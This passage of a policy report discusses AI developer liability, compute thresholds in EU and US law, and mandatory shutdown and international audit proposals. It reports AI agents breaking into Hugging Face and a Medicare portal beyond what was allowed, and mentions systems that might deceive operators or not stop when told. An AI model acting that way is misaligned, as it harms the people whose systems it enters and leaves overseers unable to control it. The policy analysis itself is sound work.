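The losses would be a harder part of the case, because they would presumably be mostly staff time and repairs, and American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses. Hugging Face could instead sue under California's anti-hacking law, which lets the owner of a computer sue but requires knowing access. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST argues the agents "knowingly" entered the systems and that OpenAI's staff had "actual knowledge" or were wilfully blind. Courts have not settled whether what an agent "knows" counts as its developer's knowledge.

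Another California law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI therefore cannot avoid liability by blaming its agents. But defendants can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, the defence that Bengio and colleagues wanted to restrict.

Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have to show that the agents caused its losses, and OpenAI's own report on the incident would provide much of the proof. But a judge would first have to accept that testing hacking agents without their usual safeguards is as dangerous as blasting, and no settled rule classifies it that way.

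A product liability claim would probably fail because there was no product on the market. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA é "próximo de zero"* (2026), OpenAI identified the main cause as a research model it had not released. A duty that covers all "harms from their models", like the one in the consensus paper, would include accidents inside laboratories that product law does not cover.

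A victim also has to know about the harm. In June 2026 another OpenAI agent entered a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. If victims could trace only one harm in three to its source, the damages that the developer in the first example would expect to pay would fall from $60 million to $20 million, no more than the monitoring costs.

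### "Accountability" in the summit texts

At the first two summits, governments used the word "accountability" in a different sense from the scientists. In the Bletchley Declaration, they encouraged those involved in AI to provide "transparency and accountability on their plans", which a company can do without compensating anyone for harm. The declaration also gives frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility", which concerns testing, evaluation and similar measures.

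The ministers in Seoul came closer to addressing liability. In the statement reproduced by the Australian government, they encouraged organisations to promote accountability by "seeking to assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts". The remedy here is something a company seeks to provide voluntarily, rather than what a court grants a successful claimant. A developer could remedy an impact by correcting the fault without compensating the victims.

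In the commitments announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, companies describe themselves as "accountable for safely developing and deploying" their models, and promise "internal accountability and governance frameworks" to achieve this. These frameworks would make managers answer to the company's board, but an injured person would gain nothing from them.

A right to compensation requires a person who may sue, a standard that the defendant has failed to meet, and a court that can order payment. None of these texts provides any of the three. OpenAI's response to the Australian incidents illustrates how much accountability can differ from liability. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and wrote that it would "take accountability" partly by working with Australia on how to identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour. This help may well be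 useful, but OpenAI chose its form and amount.

This report therefore counts liability as absent from the declarations. Neither governments nor companies made the voluntary equivalent, a promise to compensate victims. Reading "remedy adverse impacts" as such a promise would be generous, because the phrase does not mention payment or the people harmed.

### One European directive withdrawn, another revised

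In September 2022, more than a year before Bletchley, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault-based claims easier to win. Judges could have ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a judge could under certain conditions have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output.

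The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, because it foresaw no agreement among legislators. Officials prepare such programmes well in advance, so the shared date is not evidence that the summit caused the withdrawal. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament split over whether to bring AI liability rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

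The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive, and the new version covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software and AI systems as products, including those used over the internet. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that claimants must prove a defect and a causal link, but not fault, and that a court judging the defect may consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm and does not cap compensation.

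The directive makes proof easier. A court may order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses, as The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) describes. A company also remains fully liable if a hacker exploited a weakness in its product. In a counterpart to the second half of the scientists' demand, the directive's preamble provides that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

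But the directive lets only natural persons claim, so a hacked company cannot use it, and it does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses its customer's money. The firm that sells the agent under its own brand must compensate people the agent injures, but the directive does not make it repay the money. Protection will also start unevenly across member states. Germany had taken significant steps towards writing the directive into national law by late October 2026, while Spain was still at an early stage, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

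Italy has gone further on its own. A decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the company's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The first two resemble provisions the Commission had withdrawn. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products, but it doesn't expect to report until late 2027.

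### California's veto and the cases that followed

California nearly imposed a special duty of care on frontier developers in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general, rather than the victims, could have sued developers that broke these rules. Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered models because of their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He wrote that smaller models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

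This objection concerned the bill's scope and is not an argument against making developers pay for foreseeable harm. Still, SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires disclosure and incident reports but leaves out the duty of care.

American courts have begun to apply the older rules. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed after the death of a teenage user, treating the app as a product for those claims. The company later settled. OpenAI faces several suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In November 2026 it asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In a separate case, the Florida Attorney General wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable as well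 as the company. These cases are mostly about what a chatbot said to a user, so a ruling for the victims would not settle who pays when an agent acts alone.

Australia is considering a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent", one of 18 recommendations from a rapid government review after the Medicare incident. A company would commit it if its model engaged in harmful activity and it had not taken reasonable preventive measures, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The standard is close to the scientists' "foreseen and prevented", but a fine would go to the state rather than to anyone harmed. Prosecutors would also have to show what precautions were reasonable, and the government has not yet defined the knowledge or negligence they must prove, as Edison notes in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies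 Liable*. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

### Objections from industry and open-source developers

When the consensus paper first appeared, Insurance Journal reported that some companies feared high compliance costs and "disproportionate liability risks". Russell replied that it was "ridiculous" to say that regulation stifles innovation, and that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. He was right about how little regulation there was, but he did not address the worry about disproportionate liability. A single model serves millions of people, so one mistake could produce thousands of claims. A better answer is that the demand covers only harms that a developer could reasonably foresee and prevent. Under a fault-based rule, a company that took sensible precautions would owe nothing.

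Courts can already divide responsibility among several wrongdoers, so a developer could have to pay part of the damages when a customer commits the crime, though companies also object to this. The developer's share should depend on how easily it could have blocked the misuse. A car maker is not liable when robbers use its car to rob a bank, but if it sold a car with a known brake fault, it could not blame a bad driver for the whole accident.

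The innovation argument is stronger for new companies. Established developers can afford lawyers and insurance, while a start-up may abandon a useful product because nobody can tell it how large the risk is. Users also enjoy many benefits that a developer cannot charge for, so a developer that pays for all the harm may release too little. Stanciuc reported that a Green member of the European Parliament answered the general complaint in the October debate by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works for plainly defective products but is less helpful where nobody has agreed what a safe model is. Clear standards would help start-ups more than immunity would, because a small company would know how much care is enough.

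Open-source developers cannot recall a dangerous copy, and many are volunteers without money. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product may be liable. SB 1047 would have shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a covered model. Both rules place the burden on companies that can afford it, but they do less for someone injured by a modified free model if the person who used it cannot be found. A large developer that publishes its model's weights has its last chance to prevent foreseeable misuse before publication, so a court applying the scientists' standard would have to judge the decision to publish.

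Liability also works slowly, and no court can compensate people for an irreversible catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues seem to have accepted these limits, because they wanted liability to work "together with consequential evaluations and safety cases".

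## Computing power as the trigger for legal duties

A duty to register a model, prove it safe or pay for the harm it causes needs a threshold, so that it doesn't apply to small projects such as a student's homework. Most legislators have based the threshold on computing power, though they could also use what a model can do, what it cost or how many people use it. The idea of a computing threshold appears in only one phrase of one of the scientists' statements and in none of the summit declarations, but it has become law in the European Union, California and New York.

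### Requests without a figure

Only the IDAIS statement from Beijing names compute as a trigger, and it lets governments choose between compute and capability. Bengio and colleagues preferred capability milestones, so that strict rules would take effect quickly if AI advanced quickly and relax if it did not. They also wanted regulators to monitor the use of supercomputers. The signatories of the Ditchley statement, which CHAI published, similarly asked governments to "monitor large-scale data centers". Such monitoring would show who could train a frontier model, but it would not determine when a legal duty begins.

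None of these texts gives a threshold in FLOP. One was available from 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^26. The Ditchley meeting had already ended, and its statement came out the next day, but the Beijing signatories had more than four months to endorse the figure or propose another. A statement without a number was probably easier to sign and will not go out of date as quickly, but it also left governments free to set the threshold so high that no model would reach it.

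### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A language model contains parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the usual estimate of training compute, C, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict each token. It needs about 4 more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter.

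If a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, its training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American laws' threshold of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3 405B is about this size, and Austria's regulator RTR puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would quadruple the company's compute to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

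Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts towards N. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were used for each token, the same run would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below both thresholds.

### Why compute is easy to count

A developer has to reserve chips and electricity before training starts, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. It knows much less about what the model will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues write that unforeseen capabilities appear as developers scale up their systems, and that people often discover them only after deployment. This is a problem for their own proposal, because a rule triggered by a capability milestone may not take effect until the model is already in use. They wanted research on predicting capabilities before training, which would reduce this problem.

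Compute also depends on physical equipment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, quotes a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Few companies make advanced AI chips, governments can block their sale, and inspectors can count the chips in a building.

Nvidia's H100, a common training chip in 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 16,000 of these chips would take about 65 days to complete the run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could calculate an upper limit of 9 × 10^25 by assuming that every chip had worked at full speed throughout. That would prove that the developer had stayed below 10^26, but it would not show whether it had crossed 10^25.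 For the lower threshold, the inspector would need the developer's records or measurements of how busy the chips had been.

Companies that rent out computing power could supply some of this evidence. Scholefield and colleagues want governments to make cloud providers check who their customers are, as banks do, and report how much compute each customer uses. A provider can usually tell whether a customer is training a model or serving users, even without reading the customer's data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy around the clock for weeks while they exchange results. Chips that serve users work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with demand.

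Research is harder to classify. Training a small model to study deception produces much the same pattern of traffic as training one to write better code. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of this stage generating answers.

A developer could also try to hide a run by dividing it among providers. If four providers each handled a quarter of the example run, each would see 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, and only an authority that received all four reports could add them up. Splitting a run this way is possible, but the run would take longer because chips in different places exchange data more slowly.

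Scholefield and colleagues also review methods that do not rely on the provider's cooperation. Authorities could trace chips through customs and financial records, which the review considers the most feasible method. Satellite images, infrared images and electricity use can reveal a large data centre. Inspectors could visit a site routinely or at another state's request, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Building checks into the chips, such as identifiers that reveal their location or software that detects unauthorised clusters, is the least feasible method at present. It needs more research, and states might have to replace or refit chips already in use.

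*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the threshold rules it examined, including the EU's and the former American one, rely on figures that developers report themselves. No government had set up an independent technical way to check those figures or to detect a training run that a developer kept secret. The argument that governments can verify compute therefore rests mostly on checks they could build, and for now a dishonest developer can misreport a FLOP count about as easily as a test result.

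### Capable models that need less compute

A compute threshold makes sense only if models trained with more compute are generally more capable, as they were for years. But Bengio and colleagues report that training algorithms become about 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could reproduce the example model with less than 10^25 FLOP about 17 months later. The new model would have the same capabilities and any dangers of the original, but it would fall below the EU's threshold.

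A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies spend more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at roughly six months, which means a tenfold increase in about 20 months. If only the largest model exceeds the threshold in one year, models may routinely exceed it three years later. So an unrevised threshold eventually includes ordinary models the legislators never had in mind, while missing small, efficient ones they would have wanted to include.

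Distillation makes it easier to stay below the threshold. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small one gains some of the large one's ability. Training a small model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. But the EU act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward the total. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote all 15 trillion tokens, at about 2 operations per parameter for each token, this would add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and put the small model over the threshold. If it wrote only a tenth of them, the small model would stay well below the threshold. A developer that bought the answers from another company might not know how much compute they took.

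Small models also catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest evidence against using compute as a measure of capability. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

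The reason was reinforcement learning and related work that comes after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything afterwards. Then new methods for training "reasoning" models made the later stage much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

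A tenfold saving in pre-training compute could change which legal thresholds a model crosses. A model with 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 of later training is above the American threshold. A model with 10^25 and 10^24 might perform equally well, but its total of 1.1 × 10^25 is barely above the European threshold. Epoch AI based the tenfold figure on limited data, and the size of the saving varies with the test. Its compute figures for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are also estimates because OpenAI has not published the real ones, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether either model crossed 10^26.

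Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI probably used a smaller model for GPT-5 because it was in a hurry and had not yet learned to apply the new training methods on a larger scale. Developers were increasing the compute for later stages of training so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. If that pattern holds, GPT-5 was a temporary exception. But regulators would most want to know about a model that advances the frontier, and GPT-5 shows that such a model can use less training compute than its predecessor.

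A model can also improve after training. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model lets it write a million tokens of reasoning before answering instead of a thousand, each answer takes a thousand times more compute, and the model may solve problems it would otherwise have failed. Its training compute is still 3.6 × 10^25. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that all of them depend on training compute and none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

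### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points and do not claim that FLOP measure danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute an indirect proxy for risk but prefers it because it is objective and lets a government act early, while capability tests cannot reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Scholefield and colleagues, following earlier work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, describe the threshold as an "initial filter" that selects models for a closer look. Evaluations then determine what the developer has to do.

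*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore place no burden on the rest of the industry.

Any other threshold would have faults too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides companies into two groups, so policymakers have to compromise between what they care about and what they can measure. Scholefield and colleagues describe the problems with some alternatives. The number of parameters tracks training compute but is harder to monitor, nobody has a standard way to measure the quality of training data, and expected capabilities are difficult to predict.

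The filter argument works well for harmless models above the threshold, since a closer look will clear them with modest effort. It is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them further. The law therefore needs another way to cover models, such as a power to designate them after tests or incidents raise concern. The threshold also has to change as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Most legislatures can't pass laws that quickly, so an agency would have to make the revisions.

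Even with these additions, a compute threshold may mainly give regulators time to prepare. The first model with a dangerous capability will often be a large one, and a regulator that hears about it will have some months before small models can do the same. If Epoch AI is right, the delay is under a year, but even a short warning is better than learning of the capability from an attack.

### Severe-risk thresholds in Seoul

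The governments in Seoul took up the idea of a threshold but did not tie it to compute. In the Ministerial Statement, which the Australian government reproduces, ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risks and listed what an assessment might consider: a model's capabilities, limitations and propensities, its safeguards, its foreseeable uses and misuses, its deployment setting, its reach, and "other relevant risk factors". Compute could be one of those other factors, but the ministers did not name it. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, issued at the end of the summit, likewise describes the task as agreeing when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks.

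The companies' list is similar. Under the commitments announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, companies may define their thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the deployment context or other risk factors, but "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". That condition is the best argument for using compute, since anyone with the records can check a FLOP count, whereas experts may disagree about whether a model gives meaningful help to someone making a weapon.

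A FLOP threshold sets when a duty begins, and a developer can tell months ahead that a model will reach it. But a severe-risk threshold can be applied only after somebody has examined the model. The Seoul ministers did not say who would have to examine which models, so their threshold could not trigger anything until another rule had brought a model to someone's attention.

The summit texts contain no compute trigger, and they include the capability thresholds of the Ditchley and Beijing statements only in weakened form, as a plan for further work and a set of company promises. Leaving out compute was not clearly a rebuff to the scientists, since most of their texts also favoured capability thresholds. At least some governments in Seoul considered compute usable. The United States had a threshold of 10^26 operations in force, and EU ministers gave final approval to the AI Act, with its threshold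 of 10^25, on 21 May 2024, the day of the leaders' session.

### The European threshold

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces.

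The notification duty resembles the registration of training runs that the Beijing signatories wanted. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring its computing use and notify the Commission if the total later rises above 10^25 floating-point operations.

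The notification can be short. The European Commission expects a compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 3.6 × 10^25, and an explanation of how the developer reached it. Meeting the compute threshold puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, for instance with benchmark results or forecasts. If the Commission rejects these arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

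The act also provides what a compute filter needs, a second way to cover models that fall below the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission could use this power on an efficient or distilled model, but only if someone had noticed the model first.

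Two further compute figures determine who counts as a developer of a general-purpose model. The guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language or turn text into images or video. By the 6ND formula, that is about the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. A chess program trained with ten times as much compute would not qualify, because it can only play chess. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so ordinary fine-tuning is exempt. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may change its approach.

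The duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. These can include models the company runs internally to provide a service to others, but *Beyond Training* warns that the exceptions for internal use worsen the gap after training. A laboratory that used a model only for its own research might not have to notify anyone, although the Beijing signatories wanted training runs registered regardless of how the company planned to use the model.

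The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act. It postponed many duties for AI in areas such as employment and medical devices, but the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. Companies with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties still lack technical detail. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested formal standards for general-purpose models and pointed developers to a code of practice, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

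The Commission must revise the threshold when technical progress requires it, and can do so without new legislation. If frontier training compute doubled every six months, it grew sixteenfold between the act's entry into force in August 2024 and the summer of 2026, while the threshold did not change. Raising the threshold would release ordinary models from the duties, but improving algorithms are a reason to lower it, so it isn't obvious which way the Commission should move it.

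### 10^26 in American law

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, along with how they protected the models and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23, because a much smaller model might help to design a pathogen. Basing the threshold on the type of data as well as compute was a sensible answer to the complaint that compute alone doesn't show what a model is for.

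The order also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 chips like the H100, with fast connections between the chips. At full speed, such a cluster would need less than 12 days to reach 10^26 operations, so the government would have known which companies could quickly cross the threshold. This was the closest any government came to the Ditchley demand for monitoring large data centres. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, ending the federal compute threshold.

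California brought the figure back when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, which deals with part of the problem that GPT-5 illustrates. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

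SB 53 covers models based on their size, a criterion Newsom objected to when he vetoed SB 1047. But it mainly requires disclosure, and a crude threshold is easier to accept when crossing it places little burden on a company. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

SB 53 does not let officials designate a dangerous model below the computing threshold, so an efficient model could fall outside the law entirely. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

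### Treaty proposals

Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, found that most AI treaties proposed outside governments since 2023 would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. They call such thresholds "a necessary if imperfect regulatory tool" and recommend one in their own proposed treaty. National AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold, and could add other criteria. Developers whose models exceeded it would face audits of their models, security and management. If the institutes found a risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure that development paused.

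The proposals largely agree on using computing power as the measure, but their thresholds differ widely. One by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil starts at 10^21 FLOP, about what OpenAI needed for GPT-2 in 2019. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25. Tolga Bilge would let only an international laboratory train models above 10^23 and would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which, listed under the names Al Ramiah, Scher, Miotti and Aguirre, give figures. The table shows how some of these rules and the existing laws would treat the example model.

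| Law or proposal | Reporting, licensing or other controls above | Ban above | Model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Developer must notify |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | None | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | None | Not covered |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Banned |
| Al Ramiah | None given | 10^25 | Banned |
| Scher | 10^22 | 10^24 | Banned |
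| Miotti | 10^25 | 10^27 | Licensed or monitored |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | Licensed or monitored |

Three of these plans would make it illegal to train Llama 3 405B, a model that anyone has been able to download since 2024. Their sponsors would reply that nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous, so a treaty should leave a wide margin. A government whose economy depends on such models would find that hard to accept. A threshold like 10^26 operations is easier to agree on, partly because it affects so few companies.

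Some newer proposals try to fix the weaknesses of a single limit on training compute. Scher's would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of training after the main run, which addresses the method behind GPT-5. Miotti's and Aguirre's would limit the speed of computing clusters as well as the total computation used in training. Miotti's ban applies above 10^19 operations a second. A cluster at that limit would have to run nonstop for more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which would give inspectors plenty of time to find it. Aguirre's ban applies above 10^20 operations a second, the speed at which Biden's order only required companies to file a report.

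## Mandatory shutdown and market access tied to an international audit

A compute threshold determines which duties apply to a developer's model, but some developers will ignore their duties and some countries will never enact any. The scientists addressed the first problem at Ditchley, where they demanded the termination of any AI system that crosses a red line, and the second in Beijing, where they proposed that countries with inadequate rules lose access to world markets.

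### Deciding that a system has crossed a line

In the statement CHAI published, the Ditchley signatories wanted "immediate termination" to cover every copy of the system and to be carried out safely as well as rapidly. They asked governments to work together to create and preserve the ability to do this. They did not say what the red lines were.

The five that the Beijing signatories supplied, in the statement from IDAIS, cover self-replication, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception.

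Three of these lines, on replication, cyberattacks and deception, concern what a system can do. Combined with the Ditchley rule, they would require a company to shut down a model if a test showed it could carry out an attack, even if it never had. That is defensible for a system that might escape control, because it may be too late to stop the system once it acts. But a security firm wants the same hacking ability to look for weaknesses in its own network.

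The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face shows how much a mandatory shutdown would depend on judgement. On a strict reading, OpenAI would have had to shut down the model behind the agents and every copy of it. A lenient regulator could have decided that the losses were too small to count as serious. Neither statement names anyone to make that decision.

### What a shutdown requires

The people carrying out a shutdown have to know where all the copies of a model are. A commercial model may run in the developer's own data centres, on rented servers and inside customers' systems, sometimes in adapted versions, and there are also backups. At two bytes per parameter, the 400-billion-parameter example model from the previous section takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running it takes at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or about two servers, while training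 it took 16,000 chips. Governments that monitored only large data centres, as the Ditchley signatories proposed, would notice the training run but not a stray copy.

A mandatory shutdown also requires legal authority over the companies that own the servers. One government's authority usually ends at its border, which is presumably why the Ditchley signatories wanted governments to cooperate. If an American developer refused to switch off a copy of its model in a Dutch data centre, Dutch officials would need their own power to order the data centre to do it.

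Finally, everyone involved should practise for a shutdown before one happens. A hospital or a payment network that depends on a model needs a substitute ready before the model is shut down. The staff also need a way to cut the power or the network connection, because a system that deceives its operators may not stop when told to. The Venice signatories wanted national authorities to prepare for such emergencies and draw up a global contingency plan together, according to IDAIS.

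In June 2026 the United States showed that part of this already works. President Trump, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, and the company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users (The National, 2026). A single government order can therefore cut off every customer's access to a model, at least while the developer controls that access. The order restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to erase them, so it fell far short of termination.

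Critics of shutdown powers could also cite this case to argue that a government could use them to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic said the government's concern about a potential security issue did not warrant these steps, according to Newsday (2026), and Trump had publicly called the company "radical left" and "woke". Published red lines and a right of appeal would make such misuse harder, but a company could appeal an immediate shutdown only after it happened.

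### Published weights

None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer has no list of the copies and no connection to them. Websites can delete the file and cloud companies can refuse to run it, which would stop many casual users but not someone with a copy on a portable drive and two servers to run it on. The Venice signatories proposed automatic checks that shut a model down when someone uses it outside its intended setting, but a person who controls the software can remove them.

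For open models, the decision therefore has to come before release. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the September 2025 appeal, offers a "termination principle" as one example of a red line. It would prohibit developing any AI system that people could not immediately shut down after losing meaningful control of it. Read literally, it would rule out publishing the weights of any model that could escape human control. Supporters of open models would answer that researchers need the weights to study safety, and that most open models are far from any red line. A ban could exempt those models, but someone might later train one to do things it could not do before, and nobody could then recall it.

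### How aviation audits countries

The market condition in the Beijing statement applies to countries rather than companies. A country that never required its developers to shut down dangerous systems could fail the international audit and lose access to global markets. The signatories did not say who the auditors would be, or whether the country would lose all its trade or only its trade in AI. In Venice they suggested an international body where AI safety authorities would work together to audit each other's rules, with loss of market access as a possible penalty.

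UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that people trust aviation because governments held its makers to account, and that AI needs the same standard, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, in turn holds governments to account in a way that closely resembles the Beijing proposal. It has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors check whether a state has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a sound procedure for certifying airlines, but they do not inspect the airlines themselves.

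If ICAO's auditors find a serious fault and the audited state does not correct it in time, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern". ICAO cannot ban anyone from flying, so other governments decide what to do. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments have to recognise another state's certificates for aircraft and crews only if that state's requirements meet the international minimum.

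In 2015, for example, ICAO's auditors found serious faults in how Thailand certified airlines. Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai airlines but let existing ones continue. The US aviation regulator, which runs its own assessments, downgraded Thailand, so Thai airlines could not open new routes to the United States. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and recertified its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its safety concern in 2017.

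States had several reasons to accept these audits. Nearly every country has an airline that needs to land in other countries, so each gains from rules that the others also follow. The United States had begun assessing foreign regulators on its own in 1992, and many governments probably preferred a neutral auditor to an American one. ICAO also began with voluntary, confidential assessments and published the results only years after the audits became compulsory.

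The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which the organisers of the Global Call cite as a success, required its members to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the treaty, unless those countries could show they kept to the same limits. Staying out therefore meant losing customers, and every UN member eventually joined.

### What AI lacks

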